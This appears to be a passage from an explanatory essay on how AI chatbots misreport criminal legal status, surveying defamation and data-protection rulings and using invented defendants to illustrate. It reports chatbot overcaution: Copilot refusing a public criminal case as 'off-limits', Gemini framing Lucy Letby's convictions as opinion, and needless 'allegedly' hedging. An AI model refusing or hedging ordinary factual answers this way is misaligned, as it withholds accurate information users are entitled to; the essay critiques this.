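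The difference between a charge and a finding of guilt is much larger. *Gobin v. Globe Publishing* began when a Kansas newspaper wrongly reported that a man charged with cruelty to animals had pleaded guilty. In 1975 the Kansas Supreme Court allowed the case to continue, but required him to prove that the newspaper had been negligent. He lost in 1982 because he could not show that the error had harmed his reputation.

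An outdated legal status is harder to classify because the original report was true. *Martin v. Hearst Corporation* (2015) involved a woman whose drug charges Connecticut prosecutors had dropped. State law then erased the record and treated her as if police had never arrested her, but newspapers left their stories about the arrest online. A federal appeals court ruled for the publishers because erasing a record does not make an accurate report of a past event false.

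That ruling protects an old article about an old event. It gives much less protection to a chatbot that reads the article years later and writes "she faces drug charges", which is a new, false statement about the present.

In the English case *Flood v Times Newspapers*, a newspaper had reported an investigation into a detective. It learned in 2007 that the investigation had found no evidence of wrongdoing, but left the online article unchanged. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2010 that the newspaper had lost its public-interest defense for the online version from the time it learned the outcome. The Supreme Court later upheld the defense for the original printed article.

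The burden of proof also matters. When the subject is of public concern, an American claimant suing a news publisher must generally prove that the statement was false, whereas in England the publisher must prove that it was true. Suppose a chatbot writes on the day of Dorrit Valmeyer's arrest that she "stole from the rowing club". If an American court applied the news-publisher rule to the chatbot's developer, she would have to prove that she did not steal. That may be harder than disproving a statement that she was "convicted of theft", which she could do with a copy of the docket.

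### Reports of court proceedings

An indictment may contain accusations that later turn out to be false. The fair-report privilege lets people repeat such accusations without proving them true, as long as they fairly and accurately report an official proceeding or document. Newspapers could hardly cover trials without this privilege.

A summary can lose this protection by overstating the document. "The indictment accuses Valmeyer of theft" is a fair report, but "the indictment found that Valmeyer stole" is not. The two American lawsuits of June 2026 over AI summaries that allegedly overstated real documents may depend on this distinction.

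Dropping the attribution can have the same effect. In *Dameron v. Washington Magazine* (1985), a magazine had written that air traffic controllers were partly to blame for a plane crash, and later argued that it had been reporting an official investigation. A federal appeals court rejected the privilege because nothing in the article told readers that the claim came from an official source. By that reasoning, if a model cuts "according to the indictment", readers may not realize that the claim is an allegation, and the developer may lose the privilege as a defense. No court appears to have decided whether an AI company can use the privilege.

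In *Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976), the US Supreme Court refused to create special constitutional protection for mistakes in reports about court cases. *Time* magazine had reported that a Florida court granted a divorce on grounds including adultery, although the court had not found adultery. The Supreme Court still sent the case back because no court had properly decided whether the magazine was at fault.

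### Fault

Public figures must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. For private people, *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) lets states set a lower standard, usually negligence, but does not let them impose liability without fault. That case also involved legal status, since a magazine had falsely implied that a lawyer had a criminal record.

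These rules assume that a writer or editor could have checked the sentence. Nobody at an AI company reads an answer before the user does, so a claimant has to show fault in something else the company did or failed to do. One possibility is the decision to release a product that makes such errors, but the judge in Walters's case rejected that argument. Another is the company's failure to act after a complaint, so it matters when Brian Hood's lawyers wrote to OpenAI and when James Keene complained to Google.

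The table applies these rules to the invented defendants. State laws differ, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Chatbot's statement | Actual status | Likely result in an American court |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2025: "Valmeyer faces a theft charge" | Arrested, not charged | Substantially true, if the court follows *Rouch* |
| 10 September 2025: "A court convicted Valmeyer of theft" | Convicted of forgery; theft charge dismissed | Uncertain: both are crimes of dishonesty, but a theft conviction means she took the money |
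| June 2026: "Valmeyer has a forgery conviction" | Conviction reversed; charge pending | False, though she still has to prove fault |
| June 2026: "A court convicted Valmeyer of forgery on 9 September 2025" | Conviction reversed; charge pending | Literally true; she would have to argue that leaving out the reversal misleads |
| July 2026: "Quorrie faces an arson charge" | Acquitted | False and damaging, though he still has to prove fault |

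Anselm Quorrie, the acquitted caretaker, would have a better case than Walters if the landlord believed the answer and refused him the flat. He is a private person, and the landlord's reliance on the claim would have caused him a loss. But he would still need to show that the developer should have caught an acquittal that only one local paper had reported. Proving fault would be much easier if he had sent the developer the verdict a month earlier and the chatbot had still repeated the charge.

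### European rules and whom they bind

The complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen relies on the GDPR's accuracy rule, which also requires personal data to be kept up to date where necessary. The rule binds controllers, the organizations or people who decide why and how to use the data. An AI company can be a controller, and so can a landlord who uses a chatbot to screen tenants. The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household use. Unlike a defamation claim, a complaint about accuracy does not require damage to reputation, so in principle it could cover understatements too.

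Article 10 of the GDPR allows a controller to process data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control, or where EU or national law authorizes it with safeguards for the people concerned. National exemptions for journalism cover much crime reporting, but an AI company that collects those news reports is not automatically exempt.

The EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to Google's search engine in *GC and Others* (2019). One person in the case had been under formal judicial investigation in France (*mise en examen*). A judge closed the proceedings against him in 2010, but many of the search results were articles from the start of the investigation that did not mention how it ended. The court ruled that the rules cover information about an investigation and trial as well as a conviction. It also ruled that they apply to a search engine when someone asks it to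 remove links, since a search company can't check every page in advance.

Even when the public interest justifies keeping the old links, the search company must order its results so that the overall picture reflects the person's current legal position, with pages containing the current information first. It must do this no later than when the person asks for removal. For Quorrie, the acquittal would appear above nine stories about the charge. The judgment concerns lists of links, and no court appears to have settled how it applies to a chatbot that writes one paragraph. But a paragraph that gives the charge and omits the acquittal seems harder to defend than a badly ordered list, because the user sees nothing else.

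The presumption of innocence, as set out in the European Convention on Human Rights and a 2016 EU directive, prohibits public authorities from describing suspects as guilty before a court has convicted them. In *Allenet de Ribemont v. France* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because senior police officers had told a press conference that a man was an instigator of a murder. The rule binds ministers, police, prosecutors and courts, but does not directly bind a company that makes a chatbot. A police force could still break it by publishing a chatbot's summary that called a suspect guilty.

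National law can go further. Article 9-1 of the French Civil Code lets a judge act against any person or company that publicly presents someone under investigation as guilty before a conviction. The judge can order a correction. This could cover an AI answer that presents *mise en examen* (formal investigation) as guilt, if a court treated the answer as a public statement by the company that provides the AI.

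### The Munich ruling

The central question in the Munich case, which involved two publishers and a warning about somebody else, was whether an AI answer is the company's own statement. On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court decided that the disputed AI Overviews were Google's own content (LG München I, 2026). In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

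German courts have generally treated search engines as a way to find other people's pages. The operator has to act only after learning of an obvious violation. The judges rejected Google's argument that the same rule should apply here. One overview began by confirming that the company was "known for" dubious practices, then listed the signs of the supposed scam and gave advice to customers. No linked page connected the publishers with the other companies, and the first source listed did not mention the publishers.

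They also found that Google could compare an overview with its source pages, and that people did not need overviews to use a search engine. If Google had not been responsible, the publishers might have had nobody to sue, because no website had made the claim.

The court ordered Google to stop making eight kinds of claim about one publisher and seven about the other, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It awarded no damages. German law does not require fault for such an order, so the publishers did not have to prove negligence or actual malice. For the most damaging factual claims, Google had to show that they were probably true, and it could not.

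The publishers won only in part. The judges refused to ban the claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector, because it was not damaging enough to make Google prove it and the publishers had not shown it to be false. By the same logic, a person whose criminal record is misstated in a trivial way might have to prove the error themselves.

The judges also did not settle whether Google is responsible from the moment a false overview appears. They suggested that a duty to check might begin only when somebody complains, but the publishers had complained in February. They decided that after a complaint, Google could not limit its checks to obvious violations. The law firm Grünecker suggests in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that this may matter more to search companies than whose statement the overview was.

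*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal the ruling, which was preliminary and not yet final at the time. Google said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

### Later German rulings

On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of AI answers in a trademark case. The answers had named branded perfumes and pointed users to cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the court saw the answers as a search and information format, not as Google's own advertising. Each statement linked to a matching search result. kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II* notes that a claim of unfair competition also failed, because the parties were not competitors.

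The law firms read the two rulings differently. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, arguing that broad liability could lead companies to block too much. SKW Schwarz argues that the rulings need not conflict, because the Munich overview went beyond its sources and the Berlin answers mostly did not. SKW Schwarz's reading seems better, especially since the Berlin case concerned trademarks, not reputation. Under that reading, an outdated legal status falls between the two cases, because an overview that faithfully paraphrases a 2025 article about Quorrie's charge adds nothing to its source but is false by July 2026.

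In a later case, Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers to searches, wrongly attributed another former professor's criminal conviction to a doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital. It also listed a suspension from work and several employment lawsuits that were not his. The doctor learned of the answers on 28 August 2026 and complained the same day, but Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September also failed. The Aachen Regional Court then held Google responsible and banned the false answers in urgent proceedings, as Pfitzer (2026) reported on 15 October in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*.

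The Aachen ruling suggests that the Munich ruling was not an isolated result. It involves a person and a conviction, while the Munich case involved companies and a consumer warning. It is also an interim order from a regional court, so it does not settle the law for the rest of Germany.

### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. His complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), alleges that Google's AI products had given users an "outrageously false" biography of him for nearly two years.

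In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), an opinion of 24 July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss Starbuck's suit. The claim rests on 22 AI answers dated 14 August to 17 October 2025. Many reported accusations by other people. Others said that Starbuck had been convicted of violating a restraining order, had been convicted of assault in 2001, and had pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Starbuck alleges that the AI invented all of this, as well as the sources it cited. According to the opinion, Google does not contend that any of the answers are true.

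Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the answers, had not supported his claim of actual malice, and had not described enough harm. A plaintiff in Delaware can survive a motion to dismiss by showing only that he could possibly win, and Adams found that Starbuck had shown this.

Some of the allegations that got Starbuck past this stage look weak. He alleges that Google's AI told him it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and that Google had deliberately designed it to harm political opponents. Google objected that he was calling the AI unreliable while relying on its answers. Adams let both statements count for now because they might be accurate. But a chatbot can invent a user count as easily as a conviction, and it normally has no reliable information about why its developer designed it as it did.

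Starbuck's earlier complaints are more promising evidence. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 answers. Adams had not seen the letters and did not know which statements they covered. If the letters listed the same false claims and reached the people responsible for the product, they could help show actual malice, which Starbuck will eventually have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

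Google relied on the ruling against Walters, but Adams distinguished it because the Georgia judge decided the case after both sides had gathered evidence. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement.

Google had accepted that AI output can be defamatory, but only for the purpose of this motion, and Adams took no position on whether such claims are viable. The opinion also does not address Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for content that others provide. No court has found that Google defamed Starbuck.

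### The dispute over disclaimers

AI companies argue that readers should judge an answer in context, including the warning that it may be wrong. A person who has read that warning has less reason to take "convicted of assault" as established fact. In Starbuck's case, Google also argues that a company that tells users to doubt its answers is not acting with actual malice. The Walters ruling supports both arguments, but ChatGPT had also given the reader in that case a more specific warning.

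Adams declined to decide either point. Starbuck's complaint did not mention a disclaimer, and the court had no evidence of what the disclaimer said, how prominent it was or who saw it. The judge in Keene's case also left the issue open.

Claimants reply that a warning attached to every answer does not show which answer is false. The warning "AI can make mistakes" gives Quorrie's landlord no particular reason to doubt the arson charge, and the landlord can easily choose another tenant. A newspaper could not avoid liability by printing "some of these stories may be wrong" on every page.

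The Munich judges largely accepted this view. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that being able to disprove a statement does not excuse the party who made it. They compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page, and noted that overviews would be far less useful if everyone had to check every link. In Pew's browsing data, people rarely click the links in AI summaries, which supports the judges' reasoning.

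But the judges noted that the overview contained no sign that it might be unreliable. Google's explanation of its sources was behind a three-dot icon. In another case, a court might therefore give more weight to a prominent warning beside the text. Such a warning would probably help a company more against a demand for damages over a first, unexpected error than against an order to stop repeating a claim it already knows is false.

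A warning about the particular claim is different. If the chatbot gives the date of Quorrie's charge and says that it found no report of the outcome, it has told the landlord nothing false.

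## Whether hedging hides what courts have decided

A developer worried about defamation suits could make its chatbot write "allegedly" before every crime, or stop it from discussing crimes. Either policy would prevent many overstatements but also hide verdicts. Once a court has convicted someone, writing "allegedly" understates the person's legal status by making the question seem open. A chatbot can also obscure a verdict by presenting it as one opinion among several, or by refusing to discuss a case that is already public.

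A misplaced "allegedly" has at least two possible causes. The model may have copied the word from an article written before the trial, or training may have made it cautious about any accusation against a named person. A researcher could separate the two by giving the model only the court's judgment. If the model still writes "allegedly", it did not copy the word from an old article.

### The BBC's question about Lucy Letby

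In December 2024 the BBC put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and asked them to use BBC articles where possible. The BBC published the results in February 2025, and *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025) describes them. BBC journalists who knew the subjects found significant issues in 51% of the answers. Gemini did worst, at more than 60%.

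When asked whether Lucy Letby, an English former neonatal nurse, was innocent, Gemini replied that it was "up to each individual to decide" whether they believed her innocent or guilty. The answer did not mention her convictions for murder and attempted murder, according to a *Guardian* report quoted by Owen (2025).

Someone who knew nothing about the case would conclude from Gemini's answer that no court had decided it. By then, juries had convicted Letby at two trials and judges had rejected two attempts to appeal. The answer was right in a narrow sense, because people can believe what they like about any verdict. Some people were already arguing in public that Letby was innocent, and Gemini may have treated the verdict like a disputed political question, on which chatbots often decline to take sides, though this is a guess based on one answer.

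This kind of answer may have become less common. When the BBC repeated its test in mid-2025, the share of answers with significant problems in separating fact from opinion fell from 12% to 3%, according to the EBU. The share of Gemini's answers with seriously inadequate context fell from 36% to 5%. The Letby answer could have been counted as either problem, but neither figure is specific to court cases.

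### A conviction under challenge

Lucy Letby's convictions still stood in early December 2026, and she was serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others, according to Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at*. She was convicted at Manchester Crown Court in August 2023 and July 2024, according to Scottish Legal News' *Miscarriages of justice body to assess Lucy Letby application*.

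Lucy Letby's convictions are also under serious challenge. In February 2025 a panel of medical experts publicly disputed the prosecution's medical evidence, and her barrister, Mark McDonald, said there was "overwhelming evidence that the convictions are unsafe", according to BreakingNews.ie. That month the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, received a preliminary application on her behalf. The CCRC's *Chair's statement on Lucy Letby application review* (2026) lists further material that arrived over the following year, most recently on 21 January 2026.

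On 17 July 2026 the CCRC directed the Metropolitan Police to look into one aspect of the original investigation, which led the police to open a formal investigation on 21 August. In November Lucy Letby's lawyers asked for an urgent review, citing reported concerns about a prosecution expert and alleged failures to disclose evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026).

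None of these steps changes her legal status. The CCRC states that guilt and innocence are matters for the courts. It refers a case to an appeal court if new evidence or argument creates a real possibility that the conviction will not be upheld. A review means only that the CCRC is examining the case. If it found such a possibility and referred the case, the conviction would still stand unless the appeal court quashed it.

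A short summary can easily blur the stages of a legal case. "Police are investigating Lucy Letby's convictions" is roughly true, but some readers may think the authorities have concluded that the verdicts were wrong, and others may think the police suspect her of something new. It would be better to write that the Criminal Cases Review Commission asked the police to make enquiries for its review.

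The CCRC's first announcement, *Lucy Letby application received by Criminal Cases Review Commission*, handles this well. It states the verdict as fact, describing Letby as "the former nurse convicted of murdering seven babies", and attributes the claim that she was wrongly convicted to her barrister.

News organizations sometimes go further and state the crime itself as fact. After a judge published a report in September 2026 on failures at the hospital where Letby had worked, CBS News ran the headline *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented*, which did not mention the convictions. Reporters commonly write this way after a guilty verdict, and the verdict supports it. But "convicted of murdering" is safer while a review is open, because it would still be a true account of what the courts did in 2023 and 2024 even if an appeal court later quashed the convictions.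 A summary written after that would also have to report the appeal.

Gemini could have answered the BBC's question in two sentences: "Juries found Lucy Letby guilty of murder and attempted murder at trials in 2023 and 2024, and judges have rejected two attempts to appeal. Some people dispute the verdicts." An answer in December 2026 would add that the Criminal Cases Review Commission is reviewing the case and that the convictions still stand.

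### Refusals

Outright refusals seem rare. In the study by the EBU and the BBC, assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or about 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first test. Gemini made 12 of the 13 refusals in that first test. When the BBC repeated the test, the only refusal was by Copilot, on one question.

One of the 17 concerned a major criminal case. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Copilot "What is the Frosta case?", and Copilot replied that the subject was "off-limits". The case, which NRK had covered intensively, was against a doctor in the small town of Frosta. In June 2025 a court convicted him of 70 counts of rape and sexual assault and 82 counts of abusing his position, and sentenced him to 21 years in prison, according to BBC News' *Norwegian doctor jailed for raping patients*.

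Copilot gave this reply in late May or early June 2025, around the time of the verdict, and a filter for sexual content might explain it. The EBU toolkit attributes refusals of this kind to guardrails the AI company added. A legal status also goes out of date easily, as it did in the toolkit itself. The toolkit was published in October 2025, about four months after the court convicted the doctor, but it quotes an NRK evaluator who describes the case as one of a doctor "being accused" of abusing patients.

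Whether a refusal does harm depends partly on what the chatbot would have said instead. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests ten leading chatbots on false claims circulating in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The EBU reports that NewsGuard links this change to the chatbots' adoption of live web search.

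| Result | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Neither | 51% | 65% |

The chatbots therefore gave more good answers as well as more false ones. NewsGuard counts both refusals and false claims as failures, and by that measure the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. If performance on the other questions stayed the same, the chatbots got about 17 of every 31 newly answered questions wrong, so a little over half of the earlier refusals had prevented a false claim and the rest had withheld a good answer.

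NewsGuard's results are only a rough guide to court cases. Its questions concern false claims chosen for the test, and it has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells data that AI developers can use as guardrails. Still, the tradeoff is probably similar for court cases. If the only record of an obscure defendant's case is one old news story, declining to state an outcome may be better than guessing. But in the Frosta case, Copilot could have found the answer in any Norwegian newspaper.

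How much a refusal matters also depends on what the user wants. When Park and colleagues asked three models to retell news articles as stories, the models declined 74 of 2,000 requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 72 of those refusals, declining about 11% of the articles it was given. A keyword search attributed 42 of the 74 to the companies' policies, but the researchers did not check the results by hand. A user who is refused a story still has the article, but a user who asks what a case is about may have nothing else to read.

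### Accounts that lose the suspect

A rewrite can also weaken an account of a crime without adding hedges, by leaving out who did it. Park and colleagues found that 8.3% of stories but only 1.4% of summaries dropped the person responsible from the description of a harmful act. They also found that 16.9% of stories and 2.4% of summaries turned a stated cause into a mere sequence of events. Two judging models agreed on at least one distortion of responsibility in 6.4% of stories and 0.4% of summaries, so the gap does not depend on one strict judge.

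The researchers also recorded whether each distortion made the perpetrator look more or less responsible. Of the 813 distortions with a clear direction, 548 (67.4%) reduced the perpetrator's apparent responsibility and 265 increased it.

In one example, the source reported that police had arrested a man in Cagliari, Italy, who had persuaded his former partner to come to his home and then "allegedly raped her". GPT-5.4 mini retold this from the point of view of a neutral observer, writing that the man invited the woman over, they talked, and the conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". This wording kept "alleged" but did not say who allegedly committed the assault.

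A program that checked only for lost hedges would pass this story. An accurate report of an arrest needs both the hedge and the name or description of the suspect, because the accusation is against a particular person. After a conviction, the same sentence would be wrong both to leave out the offender and to treat the crime as unproven.

These results come from stories told by assigned narrators. The prompt asked for a vivid account of about 200 words in the narrator's voice and emotional tone. One of the twelve narrators was the perpetrator, who might be expected to make excuses, but excluding those stories would lower the share of distortions that reduced responsibility only to about 66%.

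| Narrator | Reduced the perpetrator's responsibility | Increased it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral observer | 35 | 2 |
| Perpetrator | 165 | 72 |
| Journalist | 21 | 14 |
| Victim | 65 | 58 |
| Bereaved family | 30 | 44 |

The journalist is the narrator most like a news writer, but the 35 distortions in the journalist's stories are too few to show whether they tend in one direction. For ordinary summaries, the low distortion rate of 1.4% matters more than the direction of the distortions. The findings are more relevant to someone who asks a chatbot for a podcast script or a dramatic retelling of a real crime, where the model has freedom similar to what it had in the stories.

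### What "alleged" does to readers

Reporters use "alleged" partly to protect suspects from being judged before trial. The evidence suggests that the word protects them less than one might expect. Kreiss and colleagues asked readers of the crime stories in their 2020 SuspectGuilt corpus how likely the suspect was to be guilty and how strongly the writer believed the suspect was guilty.

The readers' own ratings leaned toward guilt, while their ratings of the writer's belief clustered around the middle. When they highlighted the words behind each rating, they picked hedges more often for the question about the writer. This fits the team's 2019 experiments on retold crime stories.

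If readers treat "allegedly" mainly as a sign of the writer's position, using it after a conviction suggests that the writer doubts the verdict or doesn't know about it. The word might also do little to improve readers' opinion of the convicted person, so it would misstate the record without protecting that person much.

The corpus can't show whether hedging hides what courts have decided. The researchers wanted cases that were still uncertain, so every story contained at least four of five word stems, such as "alleg-", "arrest-" and "accus-". There were no matching stories without hedges for comparison, and readers may not know which words influenced them. Nobody appears to have tested what happens when a story uses "allegedly" about someone a court has convicted.

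Leaving out who acted may affect readers more than the word "alleged" does. Kreiss and colleagues cite experiments by Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in which people assigned more blame and more financial liability to someone when the wording made that person the agent of an event. By that reasoning, "it escalated into an alleged sexual assault" could reduce the blame readers place on the suspect because it doesn't say who acted.

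### Rules for reporters and for models

Under the Associated Press stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, reporters should identify the source of an allegation and not use "alleged" as a routine qualifier. They should also avoid applying the word to an event that certainly happened if the only dispute is over who took part. For example, prosecutors charged Anselm Quorrie, the invented caretaker, with starting the storeroom fire. It would be wrong to write "the alleged fire", because the allegation was about who started the fire and not whether there was one.

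The EBU toolkit applies similar standards to chatbots. An answer should convey as much certainty as the evidence warrants, and should not create false balance by leaving out how much weight each side's view deserves. Guardrails should also be "not too restrictive".

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describe how each company wants its models to behave, do not appear to contain a rule about criminal accusations as precise as the stylebook's. Both ask for honesty about uncertainty and respect for privacy. The February 2025 edition of the Model Spec also says that no topic is off limits in itself, although other rules can restrict an answer. The constitution, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be even-handed on contested questions but to speak plainly where the evidence is clear, and it describes needless caveats as a fault.

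The first draft of the Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. If a court has convicted a woman of forgery, "she allegedly committed forgery" is closer to a wrong answer than to a hedged right one, because "allegedly" in a crime report means that nobody has proved the accusation. A model that is unsure about the conviction might therefore seem to do better on this ranking than it does when it writes "allegedly".

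A properly hedged answer would be "I believe a court convicted her of forgery in 2025, but I haven't been able to confirm it," which expresses doubt about the model's own information. Saying "allegedly" would instead cast doubt on her guilt, which the court has already decided.

### Caution, plain statement and the court record

The strongest reason for caution is that courts make mistakes. Every article that called Peter Sullivan a murderer during his decades in prison relied on a verdict that an appeal court later quashed. A chatbot may also have the wrong person or miss an appeal. Someone can lose a home or a job because of an unfounded statement of guilt, whereas adding an unnecessary "allegedly" usually does the convicted person no harm.

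But hedging can do other people a good deal of harm. A school that reads that an applicant "allegedly" assaulted a child may not realize that a jury convicted him. Victims who testified at a trial may find a chatbot describing the crime as a matter of opinion. Hedging can also harm people who have only been accused. If chatbots write "allegedly" both before and after conviction, readers will learn that the word carries no information, and it will stop protecting someone like Valmeyer on the day of her arrest.

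Naming the stage of the case, the court and the date largely addresses both concerns. The table compares this approach with hedging and with stating guilt outright.

| Case and date | "Allegedly" | Flat statement of guilt | Stage, court and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valmeyer, 4 March 2025 | Fits an accusation, but needs a source | Unsupported | Deputies arrested her on 3 March 2025 on suspicion of theft; no court has the case yet |
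| Valmeyer, October 2025 | Understates her forgery conviction | Supported for forgery, though not for theft | Kestrel County Superior Court convicted her of forgery on 9 September 2025; she has appealed |
| Valmeyer, June 2026 | Fits the reopened charge, but omits the reversal | No longer supported by a conviction | The state court of appeals reversed her forgery conviction on 18 May 2026; the charge is pending |
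| Quorrie, July 2026 | Suggests that the charge is still open | Contradicts the verdict | A jury acquitted him of arson on 12 February 2026 |

The last column is accurate in every row, and the writer never has to decide whether the person did it. It also handles Sullivan's case better than a flat statement would have. "A court convicted him of murder" was true throughout his imprisonment, but since the appeal it would mislead anyone not also told that the conviction had been quashed.

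The method reports what a court decided, but a user who asks "Did she do it?" may want more. For a disputed conviction, the answer may also need to explain the main argument against the verdict and who is making it. A summary of the Letby case that gave only the stage, court and date would be accurate but would leave out a challenge that the CCRC has been considering for well over a year.

A more serious danger is that a model required to give a court and a date may make them up. The false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen was more believable because it included real details, and an invented court would also make a false claim more believable. The model should therefore take these details from a source it has read and leave out any it cannot find.

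### An over-hedged paragraph, rewritten

Hesper Dunmallow is a fictional former manager of an English care home. In December 2026 a user asks a chatbot whether Dunmallow stole from the residents, and it replies:

> Hesper Dunmallow is a former care-home manager who faces allegations of financial irregularities. Some people claim she may have taken money from residents, while others say she is innocent. The case remains controversial, and it is up to each person to reach their own conclusion.

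Suppose the records show a conviction, a failed appeal and a pending application to the CCRC. The chatbot could have written:

> On 14 May 2024, Marlow Vale Crown Court convicted Hesper Dunmallow, a former care-home manager, of defrauding three residents. The Court of Appeal rejected her appeal on 11 March 2025. Her lawyer says the prosecution misread the home's accounts and has asked the Criminal Cases Review Commission to review the case. As of 1 December 2026, the commission had not announced a decision and the conviction stood.

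"Faces allegations" describes her position before the trial. "Some people claim" makes the jury's verdict sound like rumor, and "others maintain" hides that the person defending her is her lawyer. The rewrite names the court or person responsible for each claim. It still reports the argument that she was wrongly convicted, and adds what her lawyer thinks went wrong.

The new version is longer, but a one-sentence answer can keep the essentials: "Marlow Vale Crown Court convicted Hesper Dunmallow of fraud on 14 May 2024, and the conviction stands while a review body considers her case." If the chatbot had found only a news story from before the trial, its answer could accurately use "allegedly" for the accusation in that story, provided it also gave the date of the accusation and said who made it.
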